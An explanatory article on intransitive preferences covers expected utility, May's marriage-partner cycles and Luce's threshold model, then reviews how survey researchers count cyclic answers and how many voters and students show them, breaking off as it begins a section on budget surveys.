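# Intransitive preferences in surveys: how common they are and which respondents show them

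## What transitivity is and why expected utility needs it

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The simplest violation is a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about cycles since at least the 1950s, largely because cycles conflict with expected utility theory, which holds that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Utility here is a number that represents how much a person wants something. No such numbers can represent cyclic preferences, so if many people have them, models that assume utilities rest on a false assumption.

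Researchers look for cycles in two kinds of data. In surveys and experiments, they use paired comparisons, which ask respondents which of two alternatives they prefer, and check whether the answers are consistent. In purchase records, they check whether what a household bought one week contradicts what it bought in other weeks. In both cases they observe choices and have to infer preferences from them.

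### Preference, indifference and order

Nora is deciding between curry, pasta and soup for dinner. Her preferences, in the sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), are her own comparative evaluations of the three meals, not judgments of how good the meals are by some outside standard.

Theorists usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", and use it to define strict preference and indifference. Nora strictly prefers curry to pasta if she finds curry at least as good as pasta but does not find pasta at least as good as curry. She is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as good as the other. From here on, "prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers".

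Her preferences are complete if, for any two meals, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Completeness allows ties, but it rules out being unable to compare the two. This assumption is harmless for meals but less so for other choices. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, which is not the same as finding the two losses equally bad.

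In its full form, transitivity applies to "at least as good as". If curry is at least as good as pasta for her, and pasta is at least as good as soup, then curry must be at least as good as soup. This rule implies that strict preference is transitive and that indifference is too. One of these narrower rules can hold without the other, as the coffee cup example below shows. Preferences that are complete and transitive form an ordering, which is a ranking from top to bottom with ties allowed.

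Suppose Nora is never indifferent between two meals. Three meals make three pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are eight possible patterns. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A triad is a set of three alternatives for which one person has compared every pair, and it is the smallest set in which a cycle can occur.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

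Expected utility concerns choices whose results are uncertain. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of curry and a 30 percent chance of soup. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed the expected utility formula two centuries earlier. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, von Neumann and Morgenstern then tried to ground the formula in axioms about preferences. These axioms impose three conditions.

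The first is ordering: preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.

The second condition is continuity. If Nora prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup, then some gamble between curry and soup is as good to her as pasta for certain. This also gives a way to measure utility. If curry has a utility of 1 and soup a utility of 0, and she is indifferent between pasta and a 70 percent chance of curry (with soup otherwise), then pasta has a utility of 0.7.

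The third condition is independence. If she prefers curry to pasta, she also prefers a coin toss between curry and soup to a coin toss between pasta and soup. Mixing the same option into both sides, with the same probability, doesn't change her preference.

The theorem is that a person meets these three conditions if and only if she maximizes expected utility. This means that every outcome can be given a utility number such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

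Now let Nora prefer curry to pasta, pasta to soup, and soup to curry, and try to find numbers for her:

- u(curry) > u(pasta) and u(pasta) > u(soup), so u(curry) > u(soup).
- But soup over curry requires u(soup) > u(curry).

No numbers can do both. The argument doesn't involve probability, so the problem extends well beyond expected utility. The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that nearly all theories of choice imply transitivity, including those meant to describe what people actually do. Any theory that gives each option a single score and has people choose the option with the highest score fails for Nora.

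Transitivity is necessary for expected utility but does not guarantee it. A person can rank every lottery without a cycle and still fail to maximize expected utility because she violates independence. Data on transitivity can therefore count against expected utility but cannot establish it. An ordering is enough to define a utility function only for choices without risk. If the menu is finite, each option can be scored by the number of options it is at least as good as, and the scores reproduce the ranking. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, credits Georg Cantor with the general result, which covers any countable set of options.

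The best-known argument for expecting people to obey transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with A again and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start over. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, and a collector who notices the pattern may stop.

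Intransitive preferences cause a milder problem even if no money changes hands. If a person with the same cycle chooses by eliminating one alternative at a time, whoever sets the order of comparison determines the choice. For example, B wins if A and C are compared first, because C beats A and B then beats C.

### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May gave an example in which a simple and fairly sensible rule produces a cycle. He described three possible spouses to 62 college students. The descriptions below come from Bar-Hillel and Margalit's *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988).

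| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Now suppose someone picks, from any two partners, the one who is better on two of the three attributes.

| Pair | More intelligent | Better looking | Wealthier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
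| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

This produces a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Each attribute on its own gives a consistent ranking, so the cycle comes entirely from the way the rule combines them. The rule ignores the size of each advantage. A student who prefers A to B has counted the step from "poor" to "well off" as one point, and the step from "plain" to "very good looking" as one point the other way. The same kind of cycle can also arise in elections, where a majority can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A, even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

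Of the 62 students, 17 had circular preferences. The other 45 gave a consistent ranking, and 21 of those ranked the partners from most to least intelligent.

If the 62 students had tossed a coin for every answer, about a quarter of them, 15 or 16, would have given circular preferences, so 17 is not a striking number by itself. But all 17 cycles ran in the direction that the two-out-of-three rule predicts. If the cycles were accidents, either direction would be equally likely, and all 17 would run the same way only about once in 65,000 tries. So it is hard to put these answers down to carelessness.

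May's (1954) experiment doesn't support the broad conclusion he drew in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. The experiment was informal, the choices were hypothetical, and he had built the three partners so that the rule would produce a cycle. Even so, almost three quarters of the students avoided a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can trade one attribute off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that they are going in a circle. In a later experiment, reported in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for short-term and for long-term relationships. Four models of transitive preference all fitted the choices better than four models that allow cycles.

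Still, the example shows that a cycle can have a reason behind it, and this remains true when each option has a large advantage over the next. Suppose a person choosing among twelve options with twelve attributes switches only to an option that is better on at least eleven of them. Even this cautious rule can produce a cycle. If the options rank 1, 2, 3 and so on to 12 on the first attribute, 2, 3, 4 and so on to 12 and then 1 on the second, and the order shifts by one place with each further attribute, then option 1 beats option 2 on eleven attributes, option 2 beats option 3 on eleven, and so on to option 12, which beats option 1 on eleven.

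### Differences too small to notice

Indifference can also fail to be transitive because people cannot detect small differences. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce imagined a man who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose he is given 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, so that the last has five. He cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, so he is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

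There is no strict cycle here. The man likes less sugar, and wherever he can taste a difference he chooses accordingly. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, showed that preferences of this kind amount to a utility theory with a "just noticeable difference" built in. In the simplest version, with a fixed threshold, a person strictly prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

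where δ is the smallest gap he can detect. Going from one strictly preferred cup to a still better one always raises utility by more than δ, so he can never come back to where he started. Transitivity of strict preference survives, and so do the utility numbers. Luce's coffee drinker breaks the full ordering condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but mildly, and it would be odd to treat him as a serious problem for expected utility.

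A man who sees no difference between three neighbouring cups can still appear to have intransitive preferences in a survey. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion article by Regenwetter and his coauthors, stresses that the usual format makes respondents pick one of two alternatives and doesn't let them answer "no difference". If the man has to choose within each pair of cups, he can only guess, and his guesses will form a cycle one time in four.

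A threshold does produce real cycles once a second attribute breaks the ties. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so she treats candidates within three points of each other as equal and hires the one with more experience. (Bar-Hillel and Margalit put the cut-off at less than three points, but their example produces a cycle only if a gap of exactly three also counts as a tie.) The first candidate has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, the second 117 and three years, and the third 120 and none. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience. But she prefers the third to the first, because their IQs are five points apart. Unlike the coffee drinker, she has a strict preference between every pair.

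### Answers, purchases and preferences

May's students had no money at stake when they stated their choices. Purchases involve real money, but they are harder to interpret. A shopper picks one basket from everything she could have afforded at that week's prices, and the researcher infers that she preferred it to all the rest, though she may have considered only a few. Nobody asks her about a particular pair. Observations are weeks or months apart, and she may be buying for a family whose members disagree. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed removing the gap between preferences and choices by defining preferences in terms of choices. Economists have mostly not followed him, and his definition would be a bad one to use here because every mistaken answer would count as a preference.

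Intransitive answers are observed answers that contain a cycle, whatever caused it. Intransitive preferences are underlying preferences that contain a cycle even when the person makes no mistakes. The employer in Tversky's example has both. The coffee drinker who has to guess gives intransitive answers, but his strict preferences contain no cycle.

Choices can form a cycle without intransitive preferences even when there is no error or forced guessing. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim concludes that she is irrational, but she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, which is a different building on each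 of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her three rankings by distance are the same three that May's partners have on intelligence, looks and wealth. Someone who follows the two-out-of-three rule applies all three rankings at once, and so has a cycle at a single moment. The advisor uses one ranking per day and never has a cycle, though her choices added up over a term look the same.

A survey therefore has to do more than count cycles. The count measures how common intransitive answers are, and its meaning depends on whether it is a share of triads or of respondents. Expected utility is concerned with the share of people who would still give cyclic answers if they made no errors, could say when they were indifferent, and did not change their minds between questions. Researchers can't observe that share directly, so they have to estimate it from the answers, either by asking the same questions more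 than once or by assuming something about how people make mistakes.

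## How cycles are counted in survey answers

To count cycles, a researcher chooses some alternatives, asks each respondent about every pair, and checks whether the answers fit a ranking. With k alternatives there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so three alternatives take 3 questions, four take 6 and seven take 21.

Alvarez and Kiewiet (2005), in *Rationality and the Recall*, used this method with 1,500 registered California voters around the 2003 election that removed Governor Gray Davis. They asked about all six pairs of the four main candidates, Davis, Arnold Schwarzenegger, Cruz Bustamante and Tom McClintock. They varied the order of the pairs and asked about them at the start of the interview, because earlier questions about candidates or issues might have led people to make their answers more consistent. Six candidates would have required fifteen questions, and surveys rarely have room for that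 many on one subject.

Asking people to rank the candidates or rate each one from 0 to 100 would be quicker, but neither method can reveal a cycle. If Nora rates curry 80, pasta 60 and soup 40, her ratings necessarily put curry above soup, and the same would be true of any three numbers in descending order. Alvarez and Kiewiet point out that even a respondent who gave every candidate a random number would appear to have transitive preferences. Rankings have the same limitation, since first, second and third place are numbers too. So the absence of cycles in ratings or rankings is not evidence of transitivity.

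Checking the triads is enough to detect whether the answers contain a cycle, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose Nora chooses curry over pasta, pasta over soup, soup over salad, and salad over curry. She has also compared curry with soup. If she chose soup, then curry, pasta and soup form a cycle. If she chose curry, then curry, soup and salad form a cycle.

### Share of triads and share of respondents

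The incidence of cycles can mean the share of triads that are cyclic or the share of respondents with at least one cyclic triad. The two can differ widely. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, asked 250 university students which of two reasons for studying mattered more to them, for 27 pairs of reasons such as interest in the subject, getting a diploma and meeting friends. They checked 27 triads per student. Only 5 percent of the triads were cyclic, but 39 percent of the students had at least one cyclic triad.

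The share of respondents with at least one cycle rises with the number of alternatives. Four alternatives contain 4 triads, five contain 10 and six contain 20, so more alternatives give more chances for a cycle. A respondent who has a cycle among four alternatives still has it when the researcher adds a fifth, and one who had none may now get one. The share of triads that are cyclic does not automatically rise in this way. A percentage of intransitive respondents therefore means little without the number of alternatives they compared.

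### What random answers would produce

Suppose a respondent tosses a coin for every question. Each answer can go two ways, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of answers, all equally likely. The sets without a cycle are the ones that match a ranking, and k alternatives can be ranked in k! ways (k × (k−1) × … × 1). The chance that a coin-tosser gives at least one cycle is therefore

1 − k!/2^(k(k−1)/2).

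| Alternatives | Questions | Triads | Possible sets of answers | Sets without a cycle | Coin-tossers with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 32,768 | 720 | 97.8% |

The expected share of cyclic triads is 25 percent in every row, since any one triad is a three-alternative survey in miniature.

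When a survey compares only a few alternatives, perfectly consistent answers are weak evidence that the respondent was paying attention. Someone who chooses at random between each pair of five alternatives produces no cycles 11.7 percent of the time, too often to rule out guessing at the usual 5 percent level. With six alternatives, the figure falls to 2.2 percent. For larger sets, Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* gives the number of cyclic triads a respondent may have before guessing can no longer be ruled out. The limit is 3 of 35 triads for seven alternatives and 13 of 84 for nine, while random answers produce about 9 and 21 on average.

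### What occasional mistakes would produce

Few respondents answer every question at random, so it is more useful to ask how many cycles would come from people who have a ranking and sometimes slip. Let Nora rank curry first, pasta second and soup third, and let e be her error rate, the probability that her answer to one question is the opposite of what she prefers. She can produce a cycle in two ways:

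- She gets curry–pasta and pasta–soup right but wrongly picks soup over curry. The probability is (1−e)(1−e)e.
- She gets curry–pasta and pasta–soup both wrong but correctly picks curry over soup. The probability is e × e × (1−e).

The sum is e(1−e)[(1−e) + e], which simplifies to e(1−e). An error rate of 5 percent produces a cycle 4.75 percent of the time, and an error rate of 10 percent produces one 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the rate of cycles is 25 percent, the same as for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

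Counting cycles misses most mistakes. If Nora has a 5 percent chance of error on each question, she makes at least one mistake in about 14 percent of triads, but only a third of those triads contain a cycle. If she wrongly picks pasta over curry and answers the rest correctly, her answers form a consistent ranking that differs from her true one.

For more than three alternatives, the probability of a cycle can be calculated by adding them one at a time, from Nora's favorite down. Nora likes each new alternative less than all those before it, so each answer comparing it with an earlier one is right with probability 1−e. If her earlier answers contain no cycle, they put the earlier alternatives in an order, and the new answers fit that order only if the new alternative loses to everything above some point and beats everything below it. For a fourth meal at a 5 percent error rate, the probability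 of this is 0.95³ + 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05³, or 0.905. The answers about the first three meals are free of a cycle with probability 0.9525, so the answers about all four are free of one with probability 0.862, and Nora's answers contain a cycle 13.8 percent of the time. The same steps give the other figures.

| Alternatives | Respondents with a cycle, 5% error rate | Respondents with a cycle, 10% error rate |
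|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.75% | 9% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 25.4% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 44.9% |
| 6 | 39.5% | 63.4% |

If every respondent had a strict ranking of six alternatives but got one answer in twenty wrong, about four in ten would still look intransitive.

These figures are based on four assumptions, none of which is quite true. They are that every respondent has a strict ranking, that respondents must choose one alternative from each pair, that the error rate is the same for every question and every person, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

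Mistakes are probably rarer when the alternatives are far apart. *Extracting preference relations from data* (de Chiusole, Stefanutti and Brancaccio, 2025) allows for this by giving each pair its own probability of a reversed answer. If Nora errs 10 percent of the time on every pair, she produces a cycle 9 percent of the time. If she errs only 2 percent of the time between curry and soup, and still 10 percent between neighbors in her ranking, that falls to 2.6 percent.

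People also differ in how careful they are. In Tyumeneva and Vergeles's survey, more than half the students had no cycles, while 44 percent of one student's triads were cyclic. At a given average error rate, fewer respondents have a cycle when the errors are concentrated in some of them. If half of the respondents never erred and the other half erred 10 percent of the time, about 32 percent would have a cycle among six alternatives, compared with 39.5 percent in the table for the same average error rate.

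Mistakes can also depend on each other. Someone who always picks the option on the left gives cyclic answers if A appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, but not if A is always on the left and C always on the right. This is a reason to randomize positions, as Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) did in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, where participants chose the more pleasant picture from each of the 21 possible pairs in a set of seven.

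Carelessness alone can make at most 25 percent of triads cyclic, because e(1−e) is never larger than that. Some error rate can produce any share up to 25 percent. Tyumeneva and Vergeles found that 5 percent of triads were cyclic, and people with perfectly transitive preferences would produce that share with an error rate of 5.3 percent.

The direction of the cycles is less informative than it looks, because accidental cycles will mostly run the same way if most respondents share a ranking. If Nora ranks curry first, pasta second and soup third, a single mistake about curry and soup produces one cycle, while the reverse cycle takes two mistakes. At a 5 percent error rate, the first cycle is 19 times as common as the second. Mistakes alone don't explain the results for May's students, though, because 27 percent of them had the same cycle. Mistakes produce a given cycle at most 14.8 percent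 of the time, whatever a student's true ranking and error rate.

### The coefficient of consistence

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a score for how consistent one person's answers are. It compares the number of cyclic triads, d, with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max.

A score of 1 means the answers contain no cycles, and a score of 0 means they contain the maximum possible number. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) gives this maximum for k alternatives as (k³−k)/24 when k is odd and (k³−4k)/24 when k is even. With five alternatives, at most 5 of the 10 triads can be cyclic.

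Each alternative's number of wins is enough to count the cyclic triads. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one alternative beats the other two. An alternative with w wins beats both others in w(w−1)/2 triads, so summing this over all alternatives gives the number of triads without a cycle, and the rest are cyclic.

Suppose Nora ranks five meals in the order curry, pasta, soup, omelette, salad, but one of her answers contradicts this ranking. The table shows how many wins each meal has, depending on which answer is wrong.

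| Meal | Picks pasta over curry | Picks soup over curry | Picks salad over curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pasta | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Soup | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Omelette | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salad | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistent triads | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Cyclic triads | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

One mistake can leave her score perfect or cut it to 0.4. Reversing one answer about two alternatives m places apart in the ranking creates m−1 cyclic triads. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 alternatives in which reversing one answer creates either one cycle or 100, depending on the answer. They conclude that zero cycles is a sign of transitivity, but that a positive number doesn't show how far people are from it. This objection applies to both the coefficient and the share of triads that are cyclic.

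The coefficient is also hard to compare across surveys with different numbers of alternatives. Respondents who choose at random average 0.75 with three alternatives, 0.5 with five and 0.3 with nine. On average, 25 percent of their triads are cyclic however many alternatives there are, but the largest possible share falls toward 25 percent as the number of alternatives grows.

The meaning of a low score depends on what the researcher assumes. Iida notes that in tasting tests, researchers assume that the samples have a true order and use the number of cycles to judge whether the taster is competent. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for making complex decisions by comparing options in pairs, he recommends assuming that the person is competent and using the number of cycles to judge whether the options can be ranked. Survey researchers cannot assume either that the options have a true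 order or that the respondent is competent.

### Ties and forced choices

The statistician H. A. David suggested telling people who are forced to choose between equally liked alternatives to toss a mental coin. With three alternatives, this can produce a cycle only if there is more than one tie. If Nora likes curry and pasta equally and soup less, either answer about curry and pasta gives a ranking. If she prefers curry to soup but can't separate either from pasta, her two guesses will produce a cycle one time in four, as often as Luce's coffee drinker shows one among three cups that taste the same to him. Someone who likes five alternatives exactly equally and tosses a coin for each pair will show a cycle 88.3 percent of the time, although those preferences are transitive.

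The obvious remedy is to let respondents answer "equally good". This changes the benchmark, because each of the three questions in a triad then has three possible answers, giving 27 possible patterns.

| Ties in the triad | Patterns | Transitive | Intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| One | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 14 |

With one tie, the pattern is transitive only if the two tied alternatives both beat the third or both lose to it. With two ties, the third answer must also be a tie. A respondent who picks each answer with equal probability therefore has a 14 in 27 (52 percent) chance of giving an intransitive pattern.

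The share of intransitive patterns expected from a random respondent depends on how often that respondent says "equally good", and Iida observes that there is no obvious right assumption about this. On the 17-point scale of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, only one point is a tie, so someone who picked points at random would give an intransitive pattern only about 30 percent of the time.

Researchers who allow ties must also decide which answers with ties count as intransitive. The coffee drinker could truthfully report two ties and one preference among three cups, and Tyumeneva and Vergeles would count that as a violation. Alvarez and Kiewiet didn't offer a tie, but recorded one when a voter was unable or unwilling to choose. In their survey, 82 voters ranked three candidates consistently but could not fully place the fourth. Alvarez and Kiewiet classed these voters as transitive and 49 others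 as intransitive. Tyumeneva and Vergeles's rule would have counted the 82 as intransitive too, raising the total to 131.

Researchers can create ties when they summarize repeated choices. Pfefferle and colleagues consider a rule that counts a preference only if people choose one option more than 65 percent of the time, so every split from 35:65 to 65:35 becomes a tie.

Tyumeneva and Vergeles tested whether offering a tie would get rid of the violations. They gave 94 other students the same 27 questions, with "equally important" as a third answer. The results were almost the same as before, with 4 percent of triads intransitive and 41 percent of students having at least one. They concluded that closely matched motives were not the main cause, and that some students' priorities shift from one moment or situation to the next.

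The comparison can't support that conclusion. The third answer, "equally important", removes some violations because students no longer have to guess, but it also adds new ways to be inconsistent, and the two effects could cancel out. Among students with violations, those who used "equally important" more often also had more violations, with a correlation of 0.74. Some of that correlation comes from how violations are counted, since 12 of the 19 answer patterns with a tie are intransitive, compared with 2 of the 8 without one. A student who honestly reported a tie whenever two motives were too close to separate could therefore have added to the count.

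## How many respondents give intransitive answers

In the surveys described here, between 3 and 41 percent of respondents gave at least one intransitive set of answers. People who chose at random would have given one at least 62 percent of the time. The low figures come from voters who compared a few well-known politicians, and the high ones from students who compared many reasons for going to university.

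### Voters

Brady and Ansolabehere (1989), in *The Nature of Utility Functions in Mass Publics*, used survey data on presidential candidates to test whether voters' preferences are consistent. According to Alvarez and Kiewiet's summary, one sample of 611 people compared five Democrats from the 1976 primaries (Jerry Brown, Jimmy Carter, Hubert Humphrey, Henry Jackson and Morris Udall), and about 7 percent gave intransitive answers. Another sample of 307 people compared the same five and the Republican president, Gerald Ford, and over 20 percent gave intransitive answers.

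One extra candidate should not have made that much difference. If every voter had a strict ranking and got 1.2 percent of the answers wrong, about 7 percent would have a cycle among five candidates and about 11 percent among six. To reach 20 percent with six candidates, the error rate would have to be about 2.2 percent. The gap is too large to be sampling chance. Ford is an unlikely cause because, as Alvarez and Kiewiet point out, voters could presumably tell him from five Democrats easily. But the second sample consisted of different people, and some may have grown tired because they had fifteen questions to answer instead of ten.

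Brady and Ansolabehere concluded that voters' preferences are orderly but that voters are indifferent between candidates who seem close enough, much as Luce's coffee drinker is indifferent between cups with nearly the same amount of sugar. Only about half of the respondents in the five-candidate sample ranked all five without a tie.

The 2003 California survey produced a lower figure. In *Rationality and Rationalistic Choice in the California Recall*, Alvarez and Kiewiet grouped 1,500 voters by their answers to the six questions about four candidates.

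| Answers | Voters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked all four with no ties | 761 | 50.7% |
| Ranked all four with one tie | 405 | 27.0% |
| Ranked all four with two ties | 23 | 1.5% |
| Ranked three but could not fully place the fourth | 82 | 5.5% |
| Had a favorite but no preference among the rest | 103 | 6.9% |
| Had no preference in any pair | 77 | 5.1% |
| Intransitive | 49 | 3.3% |

The 3.3 percent is a share of everyone interviewed, including the 77 people who expressed no preference and so could not have had a cycle. But the coin-tossing benchmark of 62.5 percent assumes that the respondent makes a choice in every pair. Voters who did so are all among the 761 with a complete ranking or the 49 with a cycle, so at most 49 of 810 such voters, or 6 percent, gave intransitive answers. That is still less than a tenth of the rate random answers would produce.

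Most of the 49 had an outright cycle. Others violated transitivity with a tie, for example by preferring Bustamante to Schwarzenegger and Schwarzenegger to Davis but having no preference between Bustamante and Davis. Some did both.

For many of the respondents with intransitive answers, the inconsistency had no bearing on how they would vote. Five preferred a minor candidate to all four main ones, nine did not intend to vote, and two had a clear favorite and were inconsistent only about the other three. The other 33, or 2.2 percent of the sample, might have had trouble saying whom they wanted.

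Ordinary survey error could account for a count this small. Schwarzenegger and Bustamante were the front-runners to replace Davis, so their supporters had no tactical reason to vote for anyone else. Yet 14 of the 530 who reported a vote (2.6 percent) reported voting for another candidate, which Alvarez and Kiewiet attribute to misheard questions, mistyped keys and lapses of attention. An error rate of only 1.1 percent per question would give 3.3 percent of voters a cycle among four candidates. For the voters who made a choice in every pair, an error rate of about 2 percent would be enough.

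Mistakes explain the number of cycles better than their form. With four candidates, a single mistake creates a cycle if it reverses the voter's preference between the first and third choices, the second and fourth, or the first and last. Only reversing the second and fourth leaves the favorite unbeaten, so about a third of accidental cycles should leave the voter with a clear favorite. Among the 35 voters with cycles who remain after excluding non-voters and supporters of minor candidates, only 2 had a clear favorite. Mistakes would produce about 12, and coin tosses about 7. The numbers are small and some of these voters also had ties, but a few may have been genuinely torn between their leading candidates.

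The intransitive share would rise to 8.7 percent if it included the 82 voters who could not fully place one candidate in their ranking. One of them preferred Schwarzenegger to both Davis and McClintock, and Davis to Bustamante, but had no preference between McClintock and either Democrat. Alvarez and Kiewiet think such voters have coherent preferences with a wide zone of indifference. Voting data supports this view, since only 2 of the 82 reported a vote that did not fit their stated preferences.

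The survey's main weakness is its response rate, which was about 10 percent, or 20 percent after excluding telephone numbers the interviewers could never resolve. People who agree to a telephone interview about an election are probably more interested in politics than those who hang up. Among voters with no ties, 87 percent said they would vote or had already voted, compared with 32 percent of those with no preference at all. A higher response rate would probably have produced more ties, and perhaps more cycles.

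Benjamin Radcliff analyzed American election surveys from 1972 to 1984 and, in Alvarez and Kiewiet's summary, found almost no violations of transitivity among three candidates, about 8 percent among four and over 15 percent among five. But Woon, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Trump is not a (Condorcet) loser!*, list him among the researchers who inferred preferences from feeling thermometers, which are 0-to-100 ratings and cannot reveal a cycle. His violations must therefore come from how he converted ratings into preferences, for instance by treating small gaps as ties, so they are weak evidence of how often people contradict themselves.

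Woon and his coauthors had better data for counting voters with cycles, but did not report how many there were. In early 2016 they asked 469 likely Republican primary voters to compare every pair of six candidates, as many as in Brady and Ansolabehere's larger set. They used the answers to find out whether any rival could have beaten Donald Trump head to head.

### Reasons for studying

The highest counts come from the Russian university students whom Tyumeneva and Vergeles surveyed: 39 percent of those who had to choose had at least one cycle, and 41 percent of those who could declare a tie had a violation. (For the first group, the paper gives the share without a violation as 61.8 percent, but 152 of 250 is 60.8 percent.)

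Only 5 percent of the first group's triads were cyclic, and much of the gap between that figure and 39 percent is due to the survey's design. Each student compared three statements about interest in the subject with three about outside rewards and three about social life. This gave 27 questions and 27 triads. Each answer appeared in three triads, so a single wrong answer could create up to three cyclic ones. About 60 percent of the students with violations had between one and three, which one wrong answer per student could explain. The other 40 percent, or roughly 39 students, had four or more and must have contradicted themselves at least twice.

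Every triad had some violations, with rates between 2 and 9 percent. Tyumeneva and Vergeles estimated that differences between students accounted for about 55 percent of the variation.

Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022) ran a similar survey with different statements in *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*. They asked 252 students, who received extra course points, why they had attended classes the previous week. The reasons included interest ("I am interested in learning"), outside pressure (such as avoiding trouble over exams) and having no real reason, and students could call two reasons equally important. Of 247 students, 80 (about a third) had at least one intransitive triad, and 8 percent of the triads were intransitive.

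The 8 percent rate in this paper depends on the number of triads, which needs checking because the paper's figures conflict. The text gives 27 triads for each of the 247 students, which would make 6,669, but the reported total is 2,223, or nine each. Nine is more likely, because the 27 questions divide into nine triads that share no question, and 178 violations out of 2,223 triads is 8 percent, as reported. Out of 6,669 triads, the rate would be only 2.7 percent.

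The same students also ordered things that have a correct order. They compared themselves, a best friend and their mother by age, height and weight. On average 2.6 percent of these triads were intransitive, and the highest rate was 4 percent, for weight. The rate for motives is three times as high as the rate for these facts with nine triads per student, but would be practically the same with 27.

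Even 2.6 percent is surprisingly high for such simple facts. Anyone who knows that the mother is older than both young people cannot produce a cycle for age, however they compare the two young people with each other. Some of the violations must therefore reflect careless answers, though a student might be unsure about a friend's weight. The researchers had already removed four students who said they were older than their mothers and one who claimed to be the same age, so the rate for the whole group was probably a little higher.

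Judgments about people are less consistent for vague qualities than for height. Tyumeneva and Vergeles cite an experiment by Morris, Grice and Cox in which participants compared themselves with other people on items from a neuroticism questionnaire. Their answers were intransitive in 12 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for height and weight.

Tyumeneva and her coauthors suspected that some students misunderstood the reasons. When they asked the students to sort the nine statements into the three types, 93 of the 247 put at least one in the wrong type. The paper reports that these students were more likely to give intransitive answers or use ties, with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a link in fewer than one in a hundred samples. But the reported test statistic, a chi-square of 6.52 with three degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value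 of about 0.09, so the evidence linking misreading to intransitivity is weak at best.

There is better evidence that closeness matters. The students also rated each reason from 1 to 5, and those with an intransitive triad rated interest and lack of motivation more similarly than the other students did. If a student's reasons matter about equally, small changes of mind or attention can reverse an answer. However, no particular size of gap between the ratings separated consistent students from inconsistent ones.

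Violations also clustered in certain students. If each student had an independent 8 percent chance of a violation on each of the nine triads, about 53 percent would have had at least one. Only 32 percent did, so students with violations tended to have several.

Some respondents may also give intransitive answers because 27 questions tire them. In 2024, researchers tested this by giving each respondent fewer comparisons. They found few violations, but about a quarter of respondents still had at least one. Fewer comparisons usually mean fewer triads, so the share of respondents with a violation should fall even if nobody is less tired. The drop from a third or more to a quarter is therefore not enough to show that fatigue causes violations.

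### Public budgets

*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) asked members of an Israeli internet panel what percentage of public money they would ideally give to each of three issues, such as defense, education and health. Respondents then chose between pairs of divisions that differed from their ideal.

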